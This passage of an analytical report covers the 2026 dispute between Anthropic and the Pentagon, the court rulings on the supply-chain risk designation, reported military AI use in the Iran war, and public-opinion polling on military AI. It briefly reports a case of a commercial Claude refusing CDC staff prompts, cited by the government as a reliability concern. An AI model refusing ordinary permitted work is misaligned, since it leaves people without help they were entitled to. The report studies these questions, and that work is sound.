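Hegseth argued mainly on democratic grounds, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president, Congress can change a law and judges can enforce it, but none of them controls a company's usage policy. A supplier that forbids what the law permits is in effect making military policy. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object to how another company used the same power. For example, a supplier that disapproved of an ally, or had investors in a rival state, could withhold its model at a critical moment.

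The government also sees little need for the restrictions. OpenAI reported after its negotiations that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, a contractual ban either repeats the law or lets a supplier overrule the government's reading of it.

Commanders also need tools that work when they use them. The government cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in which a commercial version of Claude refused some staff members' prompts. Michael's strongest example came from the negotiations. He said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but it would require an officer in the middle of an operation to ask a software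 company for permission.

Nobody can fully inspect a large model's internal workings, which gives the government another reason to care who trains it. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version without telling anyone. At the appeal hearing in May, one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

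Anthropic's terms could also cause trouble for the Pentagon's contractors. Michael told CNBC in November that the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in his department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". This is hard to reconcile with RedState's summary of the appeals ruling, in which Anthropic did allow weapons development. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, which a subcontractor might be using.

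Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it, because this creates uncertainty in operations.

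The Pentagon is surely entitled to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, as Amodei wrote in his refusal. The rest of its case is weaker. "Lawful" is a loose limit when the Pentagon writes many of the relevant rules itself, including the policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also worked under the restrictions for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its records mention no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March, and a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally just buy elsewhere.

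### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and misused the statute at issue in her case, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

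The deciding question in the case was whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Government lawyers said it would. Lin disagreed because the restrictions had caused no alarm for two years, the designation came up only after the dispute reached the newspapers, and officials repeatedly complained in their documents about Anthropic's statements to the press. She also cited the fact that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but this is weaker evidence because Hegseth had set the date at the meeting on 24 February, before Amodei published anything about it. Her evidence on the scale of the response is stronger, because a worry about model integrity on military systems doesn't explain a ban at the agency that regulates housing finance.

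The government had also stopped defending its most alarming claim, made in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle. Its lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin permanently blocked the designation before her but, as MeriTalk noted, left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor lawfully.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where its challenge concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that covers any supplier and does not mention adversaries. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering in the military's choice of AI during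 a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority's decision rested on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law lets the government exclude technology whose design someone may manipulate to disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant things like hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain requests. Judge Gregory Katsas answered that deliberately training a model to refuse manipulates its function, whatever the motive. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he described the prospect of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" as deeply sobering.

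Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story, quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the majority relied partly on past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed.

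Under the majority's reading of the law, other developers could also be at risk. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI promises that it "will not deploy without safety guardrails". OpenAI, however, has no open dispute with the Pentagon, and there is no sign that the government plans to use the law against it. Still, any supplier in a similar deadlock now knows that the government could use the law against them.

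A harsher threatened penalty also makes a refusal stronger evidence that a developer is sincere about safety, and an acceptance weaker evidence that it isn't. In the earlier illustration, an observer gives a developer a 30% chance of being sincere. Suppose that the danger of blacklisting means only 20% of sincere firms and 2% of insincere ones would refuse the Pentagon's terms. Of 100 firms, 6 sincere ones and 1.4 insincere ones would refuse, so a refusal raises the observer's belief in the firm's sincerity to 81%. An acceptance lowers it only to 26%, compared with 10% in the original example.

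On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court had announced no decision by late November.

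In the meantime the designation stands. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. Congress may yet restrict such designations in future disputes. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in California, mentions a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

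### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could mean anything from software that translates intercepted messages to systems that choose targets.

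The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support the Iran operations after the talks collapsed. Hegseth's order kept Anthropic's services running for up to six months, so the military could use Claude in March without breaking the ban, though some accounts present this as defiance.

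The Pentagon reportedly used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes Maven as having helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent much longer checking each target because many of them could work at once. If the military had kept 50 officers on duty around the clock, each target could have had about 72 minutes of one officer's attention, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. To judge whether the human checks were careful, an outsider would need to know not only the number of strikes but also how many people approved targets and how long they took.

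There is less evidence about Grok. According to Michael, Maven's users tried it only after the work moved off Claude. That makes it a possible successor in targeting, but doesn't show that it helped select any target in Iran, let alone in the first days of the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Intercept reports that it killed 120 schoolchildren, and Newsweek reports about 120. Both figures count only children, so neither is a full death toll.

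Explanations of the strike's cause still rest on press reports. Newsweek describes accounts, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

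Palantir's denial may be accurate. If the military's records wrongly listed the building as a military site, software that displayed the record did what its makers intended. But that would not settle the main question, which is whether the software made people less likely to notice the mistake. For example, a model could read thousands of records and put the building on a list of targets. An officer could then check the list against the same records, find that they agree, and approve the strike. A human would have made the final decision, but the check could not have caught the mistake because the model and the officer relied on the same outdated information.

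This is only one possibility. Planners might have chosen the target months earlier without any language model, or Claude might have summarised an unrelated document. To find out, investigators would need the target file, the date of the imagery, the model's inputs and outputs, and the name of whoever approved the strike. The military is most likely to have that evidence.

### What Amodei could and could not know

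Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such operations, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Such use would therefore have broken neither of Anthropic's red lines, as the company defines them. Its rule on weapons covers systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so it does not cover a strike that an officer approved, however much the officer relied on the AI.

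If he doesn't know whether Claude was involved in a strike, he cannot know from Anthropic's own information that a person properly reviewed what Claude produced. He must be relying on the military's general procedures and assurances. These may well be sound, since American forces normally require a commander to authorise a strike. But the public is then trusting the Pentagon, and Anthropic is passing on its assurance.

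Anthropic could still ask questions, but the Venezuelan episode shows how the Pentagon might react. Michael's memo counted the company's questioning of an operation among the reasons Anthropic had become a greater risk, even though Amodei had raised no objection. If a supplier cannot see how a customer uses its product, and the customer treats questions as hostile, a red line depends almost entirely on the customer's honesty. It still has some use, because officials who intend to follow their contracts will avoid a forbidden use, and a whistle-blower or a judge can cite a written ban.

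OpenAI's arrangement might do better, because staff who run the safety software could see a forbidden request and block it. This would make less difference to the public, because employees with security clearances generally cannot disclose what they see on a classified network. Outsiders might never hear of a violation that OpenAI caught, and if it caught none, they could not tell whether the Pentagon had obeyed the limits or the software had missed something.

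A single company's refusal also has a limited effect. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones already in use, guided by machine-learning software that runs on Nvidia chips. Anthropic's red line keeps Claude out of such weapons, but armies can build them without Claude, so as a safety claim the red line is credible mainly as a statement of what Anthropic will agree to sell.

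### Five days in February

The dispute, OpenAI's contract and the start of the war came so close together that people could easily have heard about all of them in a single news bulletin:

- 24 February, Tuesday: Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework that changed its pause pledge. The same day, Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to accept all lawful uses.
- 26 February, Thursday: Amodei publicly refused.
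- 27 February, Friday: Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks, and Altman announced it that night.
- 28 February, Saturday: The United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the strike on the school in Minab killed about 120 children. OpenAI published its explanation of the Pentagon deal.

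## Polls and survey experiments on military use of AI

On 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults online about the dispute for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is generally friendly to the technology industry. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives the results.

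Four more polls followed between 6 and 12 March, just after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. YouGov ran one for The Economist. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) lists no outside sponsor, though the firm polls mostly for Democratic and progressive clients. Campaign groups paid for the other two. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, hired Morning Consult for the poll reported in Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). ARI's president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. Demand Progress, which campaigns against government surveillance, hired the progressive firm Data for Progress and published *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

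### Who should set the limits

| Poll and sponsor | Dates and sample | Wording, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF (own sponsor) | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict use, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons / companies must give the military full access to ensure national security | 53% / 29% |
| YouGov (The Economist) | 6–9 March, adults, number not stated | Companies should be able to restrict military use / the military should be able to use AI tools any way it wants | 44% / 25% |
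| Change Research (no outside sponsor) | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Company decides, whatever the military wants / the two compromise / military may use any important US technology | 42% / 23% / 17% |
| Change Research, same voters | as above | Side with Anthropic, whose rules aim to prevent misuse / side with Hegseth, who sees a duty to support defence without conditions | 47% / 31% |
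| Demand Progress (own sponsor) | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Government should not be able to force unrestricted access for military operations | 53% |
| Demand Progress, same voters | as above | The same, for analysing citizens' personal data | 66% |
| Rocco (ARI) | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | Decisions on lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment | 75% |

In every poll that made people choose between the company and the Pentagon, more chose the company, by 16 to 25 points. The percentages depend a lot on the wording, which is clearest in polls that asked the same people two questions. In ITIF's poll, 67% first agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government wants to use them differently. General statements about responsibility are easy to agree with, and only 53% chose the company when a later question offered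 full military access as the alternative.

Demand Progress found a 13-point difference between asking about military operations and asking about citizens' data. A majority of Republicans (52%) joined the opposition on data. Change Research found that support for the military's position rose from 17% to 31% when the question dropped the option of a compromise and gave Hegseth's reason for wanting access. About a quarter of the public may therefore want a compromise, which most of these polls did not offer as an option.

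The sponsors probably influenced the choice of questions more than the answers. ITIF and ARI have different politics, but both hired Morning Consult and got similar results on human control of lethal force (79% and 75%). A sponsor can also choose which result to publicise. From the same poll, ITIF could have announced that 71% want the United States to research and develop AI-controlled weapons, or that only 21% want to develop and deploy them. The two figures are consistent because 49% favour research without deployment.

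None of the published poll questions includes the government's best argument, that elected officials rather than a supplier should set military policy. They describe the Pentagon's side in terms of national security, duty or doing whatever it wants. They also don't offer Congress as an answer, though several voters in Change Research's poll wrote it in. A question that asked people to choose between Anthropic's limits and limits written by Congress might get a very different result.

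People who back a company's right to refuse do not necessarily trust the company, so the 53% should not be read as an endorsement of Anthropic's safety claims. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, 14% the military and 22% an independent scientific or ethics board, and 25% were unsure. Many people apparently want someone to be able to say no to the Pentagon, and in February 2026 the only candidate in the news was a company.

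### How much party explains

Republicans and Democrats agree about the limits themselves. In ITIF's poll, 81% of each said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and similar shares (71% and 74%) thought that AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. They disagree over who should enforce the limits, and the disagreement is larger in the later polls:

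| Share taking the company's side | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | 64% | 24% | 40 points |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 78% | 14% | 64 points |

Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, between the first two polls, so Republicans may have followed their president. But the wording also changed, from an ITIF question that mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which both parties dislike, to a Change Research question that mentioned Hegseth, whom Democrats dislike. Repeating ITIF's question in March could have separated the effect of Trump's order from the effect of the wording, but none of these polls did that.

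On YouGov's narrower question, 64% of Democrats backed company limits and 10% backed unrestricted military use, while 24% of Republicans backed limits and 47% backed unrestricted use. Party is clearly the strongest divider in these data, but it does not explain everything. In Change Research's poll, independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%, as did a plurality of voters from military families (44% to 35%). Some Trump voters objected on contractual grounds. One compared Anthropic to "a company who makes forks saying you aren't allowed to use them right handed".

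YouGov also found that people who think AI's effects on society will be mostly or entirely negative favoured company limits by 52% to 18%. Those who expect mostly positive effects were split, with 40% for company limits and 45% for the military. Answers differed more by party, but party and expectations overlap, since liberals are less likely than conservatives to expect good from AI. YouGov's published figures don't show how Democrats who are optimistic about AI answered.

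### Which military uses people accept

The clearest evidence on attitudes to particular uses comes from a survey that ended before the dispute. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

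In every country, people were more comfortable with the non-lethal uses than the lethal ones, and least comfortable with the fully autonomous system. Britain was the only country where that system's average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale, at 3.89. Of the three lethal uses, people were most comfortable with AI identifying targets for later strikes. Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons therefore covers the use that worries people most, while the target identification reported from Iran is a use they mostly accept.

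Among the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues examined, the belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for the six uses combined. People who scored one point higher on this belief, measured on a seven-point scale, were 0.45 points more supportive, other things being equal. The equivalent figure for hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force, was 0.17. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely predicted views on the six uses combined, though it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system.

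Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI (0.10). This can be reconciled with YouGov's result because the two surveys measured different things. YouGov placed people on a single scale from positive to negative effects, while Jungherr and colleagues asked about benefits and risks separately, so the same person could score high on both. Their result suggests that people who want limits on military AI tend to be those who see little good in the technology, and that fear of its power can even increase support for military use, perhaps because a powerful technology seems dangerous to leave to an adversary. Developers' warnings of catastrophe might therefore make military AI seem more necessary. However, the survey shows only that these attitudes occur together, and it included no questions about companies.

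In spring 2026, the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions (2026) asked whether people support AI firms working with the government on technology for national security or defence. It found that 31% supported this, 32% opposed it and 37% did neither. Republicans supported it by 47% to 19%, while Democrats opposed it by 39% to 25%. If defence work itself were a major cause of distrust, more than a third of people would probably oppose it. Far more people object to autonomous killing and domestic surveillance than to defence contracts.

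EMI bought respondents for its poll from several online panels, and support ranged from 42% on one panel to 22% on another. That 20-point gap is nearly as large as the one between Republicans and Democrats. EMI sells panel blending, so it has an interest in stressing how much panels differ. But most of the polls on the dispute also ran online, and differences of a few points between them could easily come from who happened to be on the panel.

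The military's reputation affects what a company risks by working with it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, cites an American survey published in 2020 in which the US military and university researchers were the two groups people trusted most to develop AI. Working with the military may have been an advantage then. In November 2026, only 41% of Americans had a great deal of trust in the military, down from 49% a year earlier and 70% in 2018, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). Among Democrats, the figure was 30%. A developer that signed with the Pentagon in 2025 therefore did so while public trust in the military was falling.

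### How far framing moves support

Campaigners have long used polls on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019) publicised an Ipsos survey of 26 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates. In the survey, 61% opposed such weapons and 22% supported them. The result probably reflected people's first reaction to the idea accurately, since a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter had also found a majority of Americans opposed, including a majority of military personnel.

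In 2015 Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a survey experiment to test how firm this opposition was, giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the weapons. Support was 41% among people who read that autonomous weapons would be used to attack and were no more effective than the alternatives. It was 61% among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops and were more effective, according to Biały and colleagues. Support was also higher when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons.

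Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that Horowitz's experiment gave people assumptions favourable to autonomous weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some groups had read that the weapons were no better than other weapons. He conceded that he had not included a version in which they were worse, which he strongly suspected would have increased opposition. Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, he explained, and he wanted to see what could change their minds. Carpenter's survey is the better guide to what people think unprompted, and Horowitz's to what they may think after a government has made its case. Horowitz used a convenience sample rather than a representative one, but his group without any prompts gave answers much like Carpenter's.

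Horowitz argued more broadly that many respondents have never thought about autonomous weapons and make up an opinion on the spot. The Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project also suggests this. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 48% of Americans opposed the United States developing such weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. The margin shifted 30 points towards support, although people who hear both questions may also guess the pollster's purpose.

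Framing does not always change people's views of autonomous weapons. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference, which suggests that people respond more to how accurate the weapon is than to whom it is used against.

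Open-ended answers can illustrate this but can't measure it. Slingshot Strategies recorded people's spoken answers to its questions. One question described Anthropic's refusal and the deal with OpenAI, then asked what people thought of AI in war. Most answers were hostile to it, and a 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio said "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal". In another question, Slingshot told people that AI had helped identify over 2,000 targets in Iran at a pace otherwise impossible, and the largest group of answers was supportive. The wording mentioned speed but not deaths, though some people brought up the bombed girls' school themselves.

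The polls on the dispute have the same weakness. Pollsters had to explain the dispute to many of the people they questioned, and their explanations framed it. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules exist "to prevent misuse", which is how Anthropic would describe their purpose.

### Whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes

Several safety claims about military AI depend on a human making the final decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how well this check works and whether soldiers do it better than civilians. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army officer academy where Samotin works, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

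Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a pictured aircraft and decide whether it was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. In about nine-tenths of cases, an AI or human teammate then offered its own identification, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. In the rest, they received no advice. Some participants read that the teammate, described as an AI or a human analyst, had been extensively tested, and others that it was still being tested.

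Cadets were less easily misled than the public. On the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, against the public's 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Training is one possible reason, but cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment takes practice scores into account, but the two groups still differ in many ways and were tested three years apart, in 2025 and 2022.

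Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easy round with AI advice.

One part of the experiment comes close to testing a safety claim. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The figures for young, educated members of the public were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%, though the full public sample of 9,000 did respond to the assurance. Professional training may therefore make people more attentive to claims about testing. But the assurance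 came from the researchers rather than a company, so participants did not have to decide whether to believe a seller.

None of these studies reproduces the conditions of a wartime targeting cell. The cadets could check the AI against a picture in front of them, and that kind of independent check may have been missing at Minab.

### Distrust of something few people have heard about

In a September 2026 YouGov survey for the Institute for Global Affairs, part of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, only 8% of Americans said they had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also reports that almost two thirds had heard "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all". The three figures add up to well over 100%, so they can't all be right. The two thirds may include people who had heard nothing. An earlier survey in the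 same series, the Institute for Global Affairs' *War President* (2026), had 1,000 respondents. If the September survey was about as large, the 8% represents some 80 people.

The Pentagon had not kept the practice secret. In June its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, wrote that Grok had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. His statement is much stronger official evidence of Grok's part in the war than Emil Michael's remark that Maven's users had tried Grok after the work moved off Claude, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Stanley was arguing that Elon Musk's data centres matter to national security, so he had a reason to play up Grok's role.

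The contract dispute got more attention, but not much. In ITIF's poll, 12% had heard a lot about it and 56% had heard not much or nothing. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026), the Caltech survey of registered voters, found in mid-March that 47% had heard of Anthropic, 74% of OpenAI and 15% of xAI. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. The people who know about the dispute are therefore disproportionately those who were already less inclined to trust the administration, the other party to it.

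Direct knowledge of AI companies' military work could explain only a small part of the public's distrust of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people who learn about this work lose trust in the companies. If only the 8% who have heard a lot know about it, trust in the whole population falls by 0.8 points. If the 44% in ITIF's poll who had heard more than "not much" all know about it, trust falls by 4.4 points. Pew found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in the companies even before Anthropic's refusal.

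Defence ties may also affect trust indirectly, because people may assume that technology companies work for armies without knowing of any contract. Biały and colleagues describe British focus groups from 2022 whose participants believed that militaries already used AI widely, and who drew on media and social narratives for their views. Such an assumption could add to distrust for years without showing up in polls taken before and after a new contract, because the contract would only confirm what people already thought.

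Distrust could also spread from the few people who follow the subject. Journalists, campaigners and the companies' own staff know about the defence contracts, and other people may pick up their low opinion of a company without learning the reason for it. Horowitz argues that well-informed elites shape most opinions on foreign policy, where the public knows little. This is plausible for AI developers too, but nobody has traced it. Complaints about jobs, copyright and children's safety, which journalists cover far more, would also spread this way.

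Better knowledge doesn't seem to make people comfortable with AI. In a survey of national security professionals, including retired senior officers, a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). The survey had only 111 respondents (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, supported it.

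### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have told a random half of its participants about an AI developer's defence contract and then measured whether they believed the developer's safety claims. Experiments on military AI have varied the weapon, the enemy and the adviser, but not the company. Experiments on corporate hypocrisy have varied what a company had promised, but they were not about AI or war.

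OpenAI would be the obvious subject for a survey experiment because it once banned military use and now supplies the Pentagon, so researchers could mention or omit either fact without inventing anything. All participants would read the same short description of the company and one of its commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. A quarter would read nothing else, a quarter would also read about the old ban, a quarter about the Pentagon contract, and a quarter about both. They would then say whether they expected the company to keep its commitment.

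With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Share who believe the commitment | Contract not mentioned | Contract mentioned | Effect of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ban not mentioned | 40% | 37% | −3 points |
| Old ban mentioned | 42% | 32% | −10 points |

Here the contract alone lowers trust by 3 points, which would be the effect of disliking military work. It lowers trust by 10 points when people know about the ban, and the extra 7 points would be the effect of the reversal. If the contract had the same effect in both rows, broken promises would not matter. If it had no effect in either, the distrust would have to have another cause. The two groups that read about no contract are necessary because mentioning the old ban might change people's opinion of the company even if it had kept the ban.

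Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of four groups, or 6,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 7 points. That is roughly as many people as in three of the polls on the dispute combined, which may be one reason nobody has run such a study.

Some additions would be worth the cost. Half the descriptions could truthfully stress paperwork and the other half combat, since the 2025 contracts covered both. To test the party-politics explanation, researchers could name Trump in some versions and only the Pentagon in others. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment on autonomous weapons, separated people's worries about accidents, about who would be responsible and about the indignity of automated killing. A study of AI developers could likewise separate people's reasons for disbelieving safety claims.

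Participants should also rate a claim unrelated to safety, such as how accurate the chatbot is. If the contract lowers belief in that claim as much as in the safety claim, people simply like the company less. The researchers should also ask again a few weeks later, since an effect that appears within minutes may wear off.

A survey experiment would show how much people's belief in a developer's safety claims falls when they are told about its defence contract. Researchers would have to multiply that fall by the share of people who have heard about such contracts to estimate how much of today's distrust comes from defence ties.

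## What users and employees did

In the first days of March 2026, some people acted on their opinion of an AI company by deleting an app, switching to a rival or resigning. Resignations deserve more weight as evidence of those opinions, because leaving a job can require a large sacrifice, while deleting an app takes almost no effort.

### Deletions of ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its contract for the Pentagon's classified networks on the night of Friday 27 February. The best-known figures on users' response are estimates from Sensor Tower, a market-research firm. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans deleted ChatGPT 295% more often on the Saturday than on the Friday. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily deletions were 200% higher than over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on the Saturday,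 and Claude took first place in the store's US download ranking.

The 295% figure is a change in the number of people who leave each day, not a share of users. Sensor Tower did not publish the daily number. If, for illustration, 1 user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, OpenAI would lose 4 in 1,000 over four days. At three times the usual rate it would lose 12, an extra loss of 8 in 1,000, or less than 1% of users.

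The rise lasted longer than four days. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which also uses Sensor Tower's data, puts the peak in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about 200% above the app's average. If deletions had stayed at three times the normal rate for all 16 days from the contract to the end of that week, the extra loss in the same example would be 32 users in 1,000. Some of those people probably kept using ChatGPT in a web browser.

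ChatGPT deletions were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism. But ChatGPT's monthly users also grew 62% over a year, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026). Allowing for that growth, deletions per user were roughly three times the previous year's level in March and about 40% above it in April. This rough adjustment suggests that the reaction faded a lot within weeks but had not quite ended by April.

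The 775% rise in one-star reviews is the most dramatic figure but involves the fewest people. ChatGPT received a little over 5,000 such reviews on Monday 2 March, and people can leave a bad review without giving up the app. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2%, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline. Visits to the website fell further, by 17% from the previous week.

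Claude's first place also reflects new downloads, not audience size. Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

### What the QuitGPT campaign counted

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the campaign claimed more than 2.5 million supporters as of early March. That number includes people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott on social media.

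OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on the day of the Pentagon deal, reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. If all 2.5 million had quit, OpenAI would have lost about 3 in every 1,000 weekly users. The share would be higher in the United States, where the campaign was based.

Many of the 2.5 million had also signed up before the Pentagon deal. Futurism reported 700,000 supporters in February. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the counter had reached 1.2 million by about the day of the deal. The commenter also noticed that visitors could tick several boxes, only one of them for cancelling a subscription, and that the total seemed to include anyone who had ticked any box.

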